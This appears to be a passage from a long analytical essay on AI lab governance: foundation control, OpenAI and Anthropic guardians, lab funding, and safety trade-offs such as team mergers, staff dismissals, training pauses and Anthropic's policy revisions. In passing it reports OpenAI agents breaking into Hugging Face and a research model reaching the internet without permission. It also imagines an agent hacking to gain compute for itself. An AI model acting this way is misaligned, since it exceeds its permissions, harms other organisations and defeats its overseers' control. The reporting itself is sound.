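Some companies have had mission-minded controllers for generations. Ernst Abbe, a physicist who helped make Carl Zeiss a leading maker of microscopes, created a foundation in 1889 and later gave it his share of the company. The foundation still owns the whole parent company. At Bosch, the German engineering group, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the shares but has no votes. A separate trust has 93% of the votes, and the founder's descendants have the rest.

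Hershey and Novo Nordisk also have outside shareholders. A trust that supports a school for children in need holds roughly 80% of the votes at Hershey, the American chocolate maker. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, and spends its share of the profits on research and other public causes.

Foundation-owned companies are rare in the United States, where a 1969 tax law generally keeps private foundations from owning more than 20% of a business. They are common in Denmark. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and several colleagues found that foundation-owned companies there changed managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. In an earlier study of companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange, Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that those controlled by foundations performed no worse than the others.

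Foundation control may not have caused these results. Founders usually give foundations companies that are already successful, and successful companies tend to last longer whoever owns them.

There is also little reason to assume that foundation control leads to more research. In 2024 Novo Nordisk spent about 17% of its sales on research and development, while its main rival, Eli Lilly, which has no controlling foundation, spent about 24%. One year at two companies is weak evidence, but drug companies need new drugs regardless of who controls them.

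The studies reviewed in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggest two conditions for success. Foundation directors should keep some distance from the company's managers, and they should think of themselves as the company's owners, even though they don't personally profit from it. OpenAI does poorly on the first, because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Anthropic's trustees have more distance, but their short terms and high turnover may make them less likely to think like owners.

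### Missions that need profit

Fried and Reiter argue that the success of these companies should not reassure investors in OpenAI. Neither Bosch nor the Carl Zeiss parent company has profit-seeking outside investors for its controllers to override. Hershey and Novo Nordisk do have such investors, but their controllers' missions depend on profit. The school receives more money when Hershey earns more, and the Danish foundation can fund more research when Novo Nordisk does well. OpenAI's mission, by contrast, may require it to abandon something profitable because it is dangerous.

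At Hershey, a mission that needed profit still led to a serious conflict. In July 2002 the trustees planned to sell their controlling stake so that the school would no longer depend on one company. The share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale for the sake of the local community. The trustees dropped the plan, and the price fell to $65.

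Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff measured these changes with an event study, which subtracts the change expected from the general movement of the stock market:

**Abnormal return = actual return − expected return**

The announcement produced an abnormal return of more than 25%, and the cancellation produced one of nearly −12%. Klick and Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. Fried and Reiter cite the study only as evidence that the interests of the trust and the investors do not fully match. The study also shows how a state official can affect a company that a charity controls, which matters at OpenAI because two attorneys general supervise its Foundation.

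Novo Nordisk fits their argument better. In October 2025 its chairman and six other directors announced they would leave after a disagreement with the foundation, which wanted faster and wider changes to the board. The company was losing ground to Eli Lilly at the time. The foundation's chairman then also became the company's chairman. Investors had not chosen the people who took this drastic action, but those people were trying to make the company more competitive.

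So Fried and Reiter are mostly right that these companies do not test a sharp conflict between mission and profit. But the comparison also weakens part of their argument, because ordinary investors cannot remove the people who control Hershey or Novo Nordisk either, and both companies have prospered for decades. Protecting the people in control from investors therefore probably doesn't cause the trouble by itself. The danger is greater when those people also have a costly mission that nobody can measure.

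A company could reduce that danger by making its mission more specific instead of making its guardians easier to remove. Abbe's statutes for Carl Zeiss gave workers rights such as pensions and paid holidays, which cost money but were easy to check. An AI company could similarly require its guardians to block any model that had not passed certain tests. But tests written today may miss dangers that appear later, which is one reason AI companies gave their guardians such broad missions.

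### How much three companies can prove

Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, the two companies with fully insulated guardians by Fried and Reiter's definition, both had a public breakdown, but only after about 21 years at Ben & Jerry's and nearly five at OpenAI. Two breakdowns in a combined total of about 26 years is a rate of roughly 8% a year.

Anthropic adopted its trust in 2023 and has gone about three and a half years without a breakdown. If breakdowns happen at a rate of 8% a year, a company would go that long without one about 75% of the time even if investors had no way to remove its guardians (0.92^3.5 ≈ 0.75). This is therefore very weak evidence that Anthropic's removal clause works. Fried and Reiter say they do not know why Anthropic has avoided a crisis, though they are confident that the clause makes one less likely. That confidence has to rest on reasoning about incentives, because the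 record is too short to support it.

A count of public breakdowns also leaves out times when guardians quietly succeeded. It would not include the Waterbury factory or the two models that OpenAI's safety committee formally asked the company to delay. It is also hard to say whether OpenAI's board achieved the opposite of its mission. Several safety-minded researchers left after Altman returned, but some might have left even if the board had done nothing.

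Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will copy fully insulated guardians, though they do not claim that guardians always fail. Early evidence fits this prediction. Gioino notes that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who both left OpenAI to start companies, did not give those companies guardians. Fried told Gioino that others might use Anthropic's structure if it worked for 10 or 15 years.

### What a removal clause trades away

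A clause that lets a supermajority of investors remove guardians makes the guardians more cautious, because they know they can be dismissed if they go too far. Fried and Reiter accept that this also makes guardians less able to protect the public. They expect the loss to be small in a real emergency, because investors would be unlikely to oppose guardians when humanity was at risk, and might fear public anger or government action if they did.

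Their expectation is reasonable for a large and obvious danger but less so for a smaller one. Suppose guardians want to delay a model for six months, which would cost investors $10 billion. The delay would prevent an accident that would cost investors $100 billion and everyone else $1 trillion. If the chance of the accident is r, the delay is worthwhile for investors when

**r × $100 billion > $10 billion, so r > 10%**

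and worthwhile for everyone, investors included, when

**r × $1,100 billion > $10 billion, so r > 0.9%**

If the risk is 20%, investors gain from the delay and have no reason to remove the guardians. If it is 0.1%, the delay is a mistake, and the clause lets investors prevent it. If it is 3%, the delay is worth more than three times its cost, but investors who care only about returns would still want to remove the guardians. A removal clause therefore weakens guardians most when a risk is serious for the public but too small to worry investors.

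In practice nobody knows the risk r that precisely. Guardians might believe it was 3% when it was 0.1%, and investors would have a financial reason to believe the lower figure whether or not it was true. The case for a removal clause is stronger when guardians are poor judges of technical risk than when they have good evidence and independent advice. At Anthropic, any attempt to overrule the trust may now depend more on the founders and employees than on outside investors.

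Guardians control only one company, even if nobody can remove them. If they abandon a profitable but dangerous project, a rival without guardians can take it up. Fried and Reiter therefore warn regulators not to rely on companies to install guardians voluntarily. *Amoral Drift* reaches the same conclusion from the opposite theory, arguing that citizens who believe AI is a serious threat should not leave the problem to private companies.

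## Labs funded by donors, universities or patient investors

A lab that takes no money from profit-seeking investors does not need overseers to protect it from them. Some labs are funded by gifts, public grants or an owner's other business, and a few have found investors who will wait years for a product. But these funders also make demands. Donors can decline to renew a grant, governments usually want help for local companies, and patient investors may later want a product before the next funding round.

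### Donors: Ai2 and LawZero

Paul Allen began funding the Seattle-based Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in 2014. In early 2018 he promised another $125 million over three years, which doubled its budget. He died that October, and his estate kept funding the institute. Ai2 has no shareholders, and its board hires the chief executive.

Ai2 is more open than DeepSeek. It publishes the training data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo language models along with the weights, so other researchers can repeat a step or change it. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia gave the institute $152 million over five years to build open models for scientists. Nvidia, which supplied slightly more than half, benefits when more scientists learn to work on its chips.

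Ai2's own figures give an idea of what such a grant can buy. Training the largest Olmo 3 model, released in November 2025, occupied 1,024 Nvidia chips for about 56 days. At a rent of $2 an hour for each chip, that comes to

**1,024 × 56 × 24 × $2 ≈ $2.75 million**

One year of the grant would therefore pay for 11 such runs, if Ai2 spent nothing on salaries or failed experiments. That is enough to keep about 1,700 chips running all year. Anthropic's commitments for the year after September 2026, nearly all for computing, are more than 2,000 times as large as one year of the grant.

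Donations on this scale can support good research on how models learn, but not a model that competes with the best. Ai2's donors protected its mission but could not keep several of the people carrying it out. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026, and Microsoft hired him and several of the institute's senior researchers. Microsoft could offer them far more computing power, which was probably part of the attraction.

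Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, started the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. One of them was Jaan Tallinn, who had also led Anthropic's first funding round. Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months, which implies a budget of about $20 million a year. Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, chairs the board.

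LawZero is trying to build what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. It could be used as a guardrail on a company's AI agent. Before the agent acts, the system would estimate the probability that the action causes harm and block the action if the estimate exceeds a set limit. This is a sensible project for a small budget, because LawZero does not need to build the most powerful agent. But the guardrail will protect the public only if the companies that build such agents agree to use it.

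Donors can also influence what a lab studies. Several of LawZero's early backers already considered advanced AI a grave danger, so LawZero might find it harder to get its next grant if it concluded that the danger was small. A commercial investor would push a lab towards that conclusion.

### Universities: Mila and Zhipu

Mila, also in Montreal, grew out of a research group that Bengio started at the Université de Montréal in 1993. It became a separate non-profit in 2017 and connects that university with McGill and two other local institutions. In 2019 Quebec promised it C$80 million over five years and the federal AI program promised about C$44 million, which together come to roughly C$25 million a year.

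In return, the governments wanted Mila to train students and help companies use AI. They have little control over individual scientists' findings, because the universities employ Mila's professors, many of them with tenure. The professors publish as other academics do. Bengio also stepped down as Mila's scientific director in 2025 without any dispute over shares or votes. Research's priority over profit is fairly secure at Mila, partly because the institute does not try to train the largest models and so does not need the money that would take.

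Zhipu, a Tsinghua spin-off, spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, seven times its revenue of 312 million. No university could cover such a loss. Zhipu took money from venture funds and local governments, then raised about $558 million when it listed in Hong Kong on January 8, 2026. It planned to spend most of this on its general-purpose models, so the listing paid for research, at least at first.

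The effect on openness is harder to see. Before its listing, Zhipu published the weights of a large model in 2022, kept its flagship GLM-4 closed in January 2024, and returned to open weights in July 2025, after DeepSeek had shown how much attention an open model could win. In February 2026 the newly listed company released the weights of GLM-5 and raised the price of its coding subscription by at least 30%. In March it sold a faster version, GLM-5-Turbo, without releasing the weights.

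One closed model is weak evidence of a change in policy. But Zhipu's shareholders now expect a great deal. The $95 billion market value that Jiang reported in June was more than 2,000 times Zhipu's 2024 revenue, and at that price the company must grow enormously before investors earn anything from its profits. If Zhipu ever loses customers because it releases open weights, its managers will find the practice hard to defend.

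### DeepSeek and its hedge fund

Until 2026, all of DeepSeek's money came from the balance sheet of High-Flyer, Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). High-Flyer's investors had bought into a trading business, so nobody outside could ask when the AI work would make money. 陈 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* that many people in the Chinese industry believe this freedom explains DeepSeek's breakthrough of early 2025. They may be right, though DeepSeek also had good engineers and a stock of chips that High-Flyer had bought for trading.

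When Liang took outside money in June 2026, he set unusual terms. Most investors put their money into a partnership that he manages, which owns the DeepSeek shares. They get financial information and the first chance to invest in later rounds, but they have no votes and cannot sell for five years. 陈 adds that Liang's team insisted on knowing each fund's backers. The only exception was a national AI fund, which invested about 1 billion yuan directly and got voting rights with no five-year restriction on selling.

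Some investors would not accept this. One told 刘 (*梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出*, 2026) that DeepSeek's ability was among the best in the world, but that it had disclosed too little about how it would make money and how investors could get out. The terms therefore selected for patient investors before their patience was tested.

The source for what Liang promised the others is a leaked transcript of a meeting in May. DeepSeek has not confirmed it, as Feng (2026) notes in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*. The transcript is machine-generated, and 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) warns that its names and numbers may be wrong. In it, Liang says that AGI is the company's only main goal and that products are by-products. He expects to keep releasing the strongest models openly. He also says that formal projects should take no more than half of employees' time, with the rest left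 for research they choose themselves.

Liang also says DeepSeek wants only a "reasonable profit", which he defines as earning back the price of a server in about ten months. A server that cost $300,000 and brought in $30,000 a month after running costs would meet that target. If it lasted four years at the same prices, it would bring in $1.44 million, almost five times its cost. The real profit would be much lower, because AI prices usually fall quickly and the surplus also has to pay for research, but the rule still leaves DeepSeek plenty of room to make money.

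DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says the one interest he will not give up is keeping the team together. According to 刘, the June funding round helped because employees received options. But options are worth little to employees who can never sell the shares. 林 (2026), in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*, reports that DeepSeek was preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market in 2027 and might apply by the end of 2026. Liang may need a listing to keep his team, even if he has no interest in one himself.

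The second round, in October, was twice as large as the first. 财经网's *梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), citing The Information, puts it at 105.5 billion yuan, with 27% from state investors, up from 2% in June. DeepSeek doubled its target partway through because Nvidia's best chips kept getting more expensive and it wanted a reserve in case the AI boom ended. In the transcript, Liang says that revenue of about $1 billion a year would cover all of the company's costs, including research. The round would cover nearly 16 years of such costs, so he presumably intends to spend far more.

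According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, the new investors hold their 17.3% stake in the company through a single partnership. State investors' part of that is a little under 5%. Counting the first round as well, outsiders own perhaps a quarter of DeepSeek, which is too little to remove Liang even if all of them could vote. The Chinese state has other means of influence, since it licenses AI services and must approve a listing. Yicai Global also observes that attention has turned to whether DeepSeek can deliver commercial results to match the money it has raised.

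### Investors who agree to wait

Safe Superintelligence had an even simpler plan than DeepSeek. When Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded it in June 2024, they said it would build one product, a safe superintelligence, and sell nothing before that. Investors put in $1 billion that September at a valuation of $5 billion. They added $2 billion in 2025, when its valuation reached about $30 billion, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). PitchBook, a data company, puts the total raised before Nvidia's July 2026 investment at $7 billion, so more than half of the money arrived with little publicity.

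In 2025 Meta tried to buy the company for a large sum, and Sutskever refused. Gross then left for Meta, and Sutskever became chief executive. In July 2026 the company still had no revenue, and its LinkedIn page listed only 33 staff. Investors were paying almost entirely for Sutskever's reputation, so he has great power over them whatever his voting rights are.

Sutskever has since loosened his plan. In a November 2025 podcast interview, he said he might release AI gradually, partly because people need to see powerful systems to prepare for them. This is a reasonable safety argument, and it would also appeal to investors. By August 2026, Globes thought the company might be close to showing its first product.

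Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded in early 2025, never promised a long wait before selling a product. It is a public benefit corporation and raised $2 billion that summer at a valuation of $12 billion, before it had a product. In October 2025 it began selling Tinker, a service for adapting existing models. It released its own first model, Inkling, in July 2026 with open weights, which helps it sell Tinker. Constantin (2026), in *Thinking Machines Inkling*, reports that the lab built the model for companies to adapt and admits it is not the best available.

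Press reports in 2025 said that Murati's vote on the board outweighed all the other directors' votes combined, and that the other founders had assigned her their votes. This protected her from investors but did not stop competitors from hiring her staff. One co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, went to Meta within the first year, and in January 2026 two more, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI. Стаценко reports in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that a third of the team had left by November.

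Investors stayed interested despite the departures. In September, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions at Roughly $40 Billion* reported talks at more than three times the lab's 2025 valuation. Nvidia was to provide about half of the $5 billion to $6 billion under discussion, according to Dina's *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (2026). The lab was still preparing the round in November.

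Yann LeCun's AMI Labs, in Paris, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. It is working on "world models", which learn how physical situations develop instead of predicting the next word. LeCun is executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun, who previously ran a medical AI company, is chief executive. LeBrun warned at the time that the lab was starting with fundamental research and could take years to reach commercial uses. AMI said it would publish papers and release much of its code, as FAIR did under LeCun.

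Nvidia has funded all three of these companies and Ai2. It can be patient about products because it earns money when a lab buys chips, long before the lab sells anything. Safe Superintelligence intends to use Nvidia's investment to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, and the two companies will also work together on Nvidia's present and future computing platforms. Nvidia's funding therefore brings a different kind of pressure, toward research that needs a great many chips.

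### How the labs compare

| Lab | Main funder | Yearly budget | Pressure for products | Who can dismiss the head | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2 | Allen's estate, the US government, Nvidia | At least $30 million, from the 2025 grant alone | Low | Its board | Weights, data, code and papers |
| LawZero | Donors | About $20 million at first | Low | Its board | Papers |
| Mila | Quebec, Canada and the universities | About C$25 million in the grants of 2019, besides professors' pay | Low, but it must help companies | Its board | Papers and code |
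| Zhipu | Shareholders | 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024 | High | A board that shareholders elect | Papers and most weights |
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer, then Liang and outsiders | Perhaps $1 billion, by the leaked transcript | Low but rising | In practice, only Liang | Papers and weights |
| Safe Superintelligence | Venture investors, Nvidia | Undisclosed | Low so far | Undisclosed | Almost nothing |
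| Thinking Machines Lab | Venture investors, Nvidia | Undisclosed | Moderate | In practice, only Murati, on the 2025 terms | Weights of its first model, some research |
| AMI Labs | Venture investors, Nvidia among them | Undisclosed | Low for the first years | Undisclosed | Papers and code, by its own plan |

The labs with the smallest budgets are those where a board that doesn't answer to shareholders can dismiss the head. Labs that have large budgets but still face little pressure to make products each depend on one person whom their investors trust or cannot remove.

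### Why the founders did not copy OpenAI's guardians

Sutskever and Murati had both taken part in dismissing Sam Altman in 2023. Anthropic's founders, who did create guardians, had left OpenAI three years earlier. With so few companies, this difference could be chance, but the OpenAI board's defeat would discourage most people from relying on guardians.

Guardians also slow a company down. Jesse Fried told Gioino that managers and investors at Anthropic must win over the trust or its directors as well as each other, which can "throw sand in the gears". Fried added that OpenAI chose its 2023 structure as the best it could manage after starting as a non-profit, not as the best one available. A founder starting a new lab doesn't have that constraint.

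A founder whom investors will fund on almost any terms can keep control personally. For someone who distrusts investors but trusts their own judgment, this is simpler than a trust and works immediately. But nobody can correct the founder. If Sutskever or Murati came to care more about revenue than safety, or made a bad mistake, no one outside their companies would have a duty to stop them. Murati argued in June 2026 that AI has too few structural checks (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*), although her own company has fewer than OpenAI on the terms reported in 2025.

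### Small, young or really different?

These labs may put research first only because they are young or small, and they may change as OpenAI did. OpenAI was a little over three years old when it set up its capped-profit company. Safe Superintelligence is two and a half years old and AMI Labs is about one, so neither has reached the age at which OpenAI changed.

Youth cannot be the whole explanation, because Ai2 is twelve years old and still gives away nearly everything, and Mila's history goes back more than thirty years. Both have stayed small, however, and size seems to matter more than age. A lab's patience lasts roughly as long as

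**years of freedom = cash in hand / yearly spending**

A lab with $7 billion that spends $500 million a year, including $400 million on computing, can operate for 14 years without raising more money. If it increases its computing tenfold at the same prices, it will spend $4.1 billion a year, and the $7 billion will last about 20 months. Even if its founder remains as committed to research as before, the lab will soon have to persuade investors again, and a product is the easiest way to do that.

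DeepSeek is the best argument against the view that research cannot hold out against profit. After the October round valued it at about $92 billion, and nearly two years after it became famous, it was still publishing its models and had made little effort to turn its sudden popularity into a consumer business. But High-Flyer funded it for most of that time. Its outside investors arrived only in June, most of them cannot sell until 2031, and it has not yet had to disappoint them. If it lists in 2027, it will also have shareholders who did not attend Liang's four-hour meeting and can sell on any trading day.

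## What labs gave up and what they kept when money was at stake

DeepSeek has not yet had to disappoint its outside investors. OpenAI and Anthropic have several times had to choose between money and either safety or research, and they have not always chosen the same way. A company that cares about its mission will often make the same decision as one that cares only about profit, so each case needs checking for a commercial explanation.

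### The money at stake

OpenAI has filed its prospectus confidentially, so figures on its finances come from documents reporters have seen. Revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The company spent $34 billion in 2025, about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. In the first quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $5.7 billion and an operating loss of $9.3 billion, according to 龙 (2026) in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*. Research and development alone cost $8.6 billion. By August its revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026).

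The computing bill is far larger than any of these sums. OpenAI gave investors a computing target of about $600 billion in February 2026 and a figure of $856 billion in July, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. In the July presentation, OpenAI also lowered its forecast for total cash burn to $278 billion. But its forecast for 2026 rose from $25 billion in June to $45 billion by December, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

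Anthropic's first-half revenue rose from $1.16 billion in 2025 to $16.3 billion in 2026, according to its public prospectus (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Nearly all of its reported $80 billion loss for the first half of 2026 came from a change in the accounting value of notes that convert into shares. Computing and infrastructure for research and development cost $9.7 billion, about four times the $2.4 billion cost of serving customers (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

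| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, yearly pace | Over $40 billion (August 2026) | Over $67 billion (third quarter of 2026) |
| Operating result, leaving out staff share pay | Loss of about $7 billion (first quarter of 2026) | Profit of $1.6 billion (first half of 2026, with other adjustments) |
| Cash and securities | Over $73 billion (March 2026) | $122 billion (before the listing) |
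| Computing commitments | About $750 billion to 2030 | $475 billion to $800 billion, depending on the count |

Estimates of Anthropic's commitments differ because reporters counted different contracts. Kahn counts $475 billion for cloud computing alone and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. Tully counts seven contracts worth $630 billion and finds that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that, or $441 billion.

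In June 2026, Anthropic's customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, one-fortieth of the spending that Anthropic itself had committed to and could not cancel. Most business customers pay for what they use and can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that to meet its own commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

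Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is about to run out of money. Anthropic's listing and the private sale alongside it brought its cash to roughly $240 billion. Its commitments for the first year are $70.7 billion, and the cash would cover more than three years at that rate, although later bills will probably be larger. Anthropic therefore has enough money to delay a model by a few months. OpenAI has less cash and is losing more, so it needs investors' approval much sooner.

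### The promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because the 20% applied only to computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units. The team would get 20 units in all, or five a year for four years. If OpenAI was using 500 units a year by 2026, the team's five would be 1% of the total. Still, 20% of what OpenAI had in 2023 was a lot of computing for one safety team, and researchers gave OpenAI credit for offering it.

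Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received its share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike resigned that month, within hours of Sutskever, and wrote a few days later that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then closed the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Altman replied that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

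Commercial pressure probably explains why the team did not get the chips it was promised, because ChatGPT was short of chips and any the team used could not serve customers. The team's closing is harder to attribute to commercial pressure, because Sutskever, one of its two leaders, had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier, and a team that loses both its leaders may not survive at any company. The board created the Safety and Security Committee later in the month the team closed, but there is no public sign that any director tried to enforce the promise of computing power.

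### Teams closed and merged in 2026

OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, the newsletter Platformer reported. The team's six or seven members explained the company's mission to staff and the public. OpenAI called the change a routine reorganization and gave the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. Saving money cannot have been the main reason, because the team's salaries were trivial for a company that spent $34 billion the year before. The team also did little technical safety work, so closing it is weaker evidence about OpenAI's priorities than its name might lead readers to think.

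The cuts to exploratory projects that spring had a clearer commercial purpose. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, told staff to avoid "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business customers. In March the company announced it would close Sora, its video-generation app, and in April it moved its science group into other research teams. The heads of both projects left. Sora used a lot of chips and earned little, much like the research that Meta cut when its product teams wanted more computing power. OpenAI said Sora's researchers would go on to simulate the physical world for robotics, so it cut the product more deeply than the research behind it.

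In July OpenAI merged its safety teams into research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

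A good argument for such a merger is that safety researchers who work with the people training a model can find a problem months before a separate reviewer would see the finished product. But Glaese is now responsible for the progress of research and for the teams whose findings might slow it down. If the two conflict, she may decide between them without anyone above her hearing about it. The merger might have made OpenAI faster, safer or both, but its effect on safety depends on decisions the company does not publish.

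The fate of OpenAI's Preparedness team is in dispute. The team judged whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had closed it at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company was streamlining before a stock market listing. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to Jain.

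Both accounts describe senior staff in charge of separate kinds of risk, and nobody seems to have lost a job. Constantin argues that no single team now has the whole picture, while by OpenAI's account Jain does. This difference matters most for dangers that involve more than one kind of risk, such as an agent that uses hacking skills to get more computing power for itself, because separate specialists could each find their own part of the problem tolerable. If OpenAI made the change to prepare for a listing, its motive was partly commercial, though the savings would have been small.

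### The October dismissals

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. On October 8, the researchers published a letter they had sent to the company's leaders. OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

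The researchers gave a different account, accusing the company of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). Korbak said managers had objected to how communication with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, was handled, and that talking to METR was part of the job. METR had investigated the attack on Hugging Face that summer. The three also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

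Both sides could be telling the truth as they see it. A company that works with outside evaluators needs rules about what its employees may tell them, and the three researchers may have broken those rules. OpenAI may also have punished the breach more severely because the information was embarrassing. To judge between these explanations, outsiders would need to know what the researchers told METR and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches on less sensitive subjects.

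OpenAI had a commercial reason to tightly control such information, since it was still preparing to sell shares to the public. But dismissing three safety researchers was certain to attract bad publicity, which a company thinking only of its share price would have wanted to avoid. The public record does not show whether the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which was supposed to oversee the investigation of the attack, knew about the dismissals beforehand.

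### Two pauses in training

OpenAI also paused some of its most valuable work twice between August and October 2026. On August 18, the day it denied closing the Preparedness team, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026). From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026).

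The company has not published what the pauses cost, but its research spending gives a rough upper limit for the second. OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on research and development in the first 90 days of 2026, so 11 days at that rate cost

**11 × $8.6 billion / 90 ≈ $1.05 billion**

The real loss was probably much smaller, because the pause covered only the most capable models, chips could do other work, and researchers could analyze earlier results. But spending had probably risen since the spring, and a delay of nearly two weeks matters when competitors release new models every few months.

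OpenAI had changed how it trained models by the time training resumed. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Someone must also review a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the model is safe enough, before a model moves from research to staff use and again before its release. These changes will continue to slow OpenAI's work long after the pauses.

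The pauses are the best evidence that OpenAI will make a real sacrifice for safety, but they came only after its agents had attacked another company and a model had gone online without permission. A chemical company that cared only about profit would shut down a leaking plant, because a second leak could ruin it. Similarly, OpenAI was planning a listing, which another break-in would have put at serious risk. In July, before the attack became public, OpenAI had seen suspicious behavior in the same tests and carried on. Pausing then would have been harder to explain by self-interest.

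### What Anthropic changed in its safety framework

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A safety framework sets out which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), from harmless systems at ASL-1 up to ones that could help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promised to stop training if a model reached a level before the safeguards for it were ready, and not to resume until they were. It has since rewritten the policy several times.

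| Version | Dropped or loosened | Added |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The promise to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model; the longest gap between tests grew from three months to six | A threshold for models that can automate AI research |
| May 2025 | Protection against theft by sophisticated insiders, as a requirement of ASL-3 | Nothing of similar weight |
| February 2026 | The promise to stop training alone if safeguards were not ready | Regular public reports on risk, a list of safety goals, and outside review of some reports |

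Some of these changes were sensible corrections. Anthropic had written the first version before anyone had much experience testing for catastrophic risks, and a threshold for automated research was a clear improvement. The timing of the May 2025 change is harder to defend, because a rule gives little protection if a company relaxes it just before it would apply. Anthropic removed the requirement about insiders eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it used ASL-3 safeguards.

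The February 2026 version dropped the policy's best-known promise. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time magazine that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors went ahead. Under the new policy, the company would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of a catastrophe was significant.

Kaplan's argument turns on what competitors would do. Suppose a dangerous new model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if Anthropic builds it first and a 3% chance if a less careful rival does. Suppose also that if Anthropic stopped and its rivals followed, the extra time for safety research would reduce the chance to 1%. If q is the probability that the rivals follow, stopping makes the world safer when

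**q × 1% + (1 − q) × 3% < 2%, so q > 50%**

Few people would put q that high in 2026, so on these numbers Anthropic should keep going. But that conclusion depends heavily on assuming that Anthropic is safer than its rivals. If the risk were 2% whoever built the model first, Anthropic should stop if there were any chance that the others would follow. A company that wants to keep selling has a reason to believe it is more careful than its rivals, and that belief is hard to check from inside the company.

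The change also suited Anthropic commercially. It had closed a $30 billion funding round 12 days earlier, and investors who had just valued it at $380 billion would not have welcomed a rule that could stop it from training new models. Nothing suggests that the investors asked for the change, and Kaplan's reasoning would also apply to a lab with no investors.

Under the previous version, the board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's advice is not public. Directors chosen by the trust became a majority of the board only in April, two months after the new policy took effect, so the trustees could not have relied on their own directors to block it.

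### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

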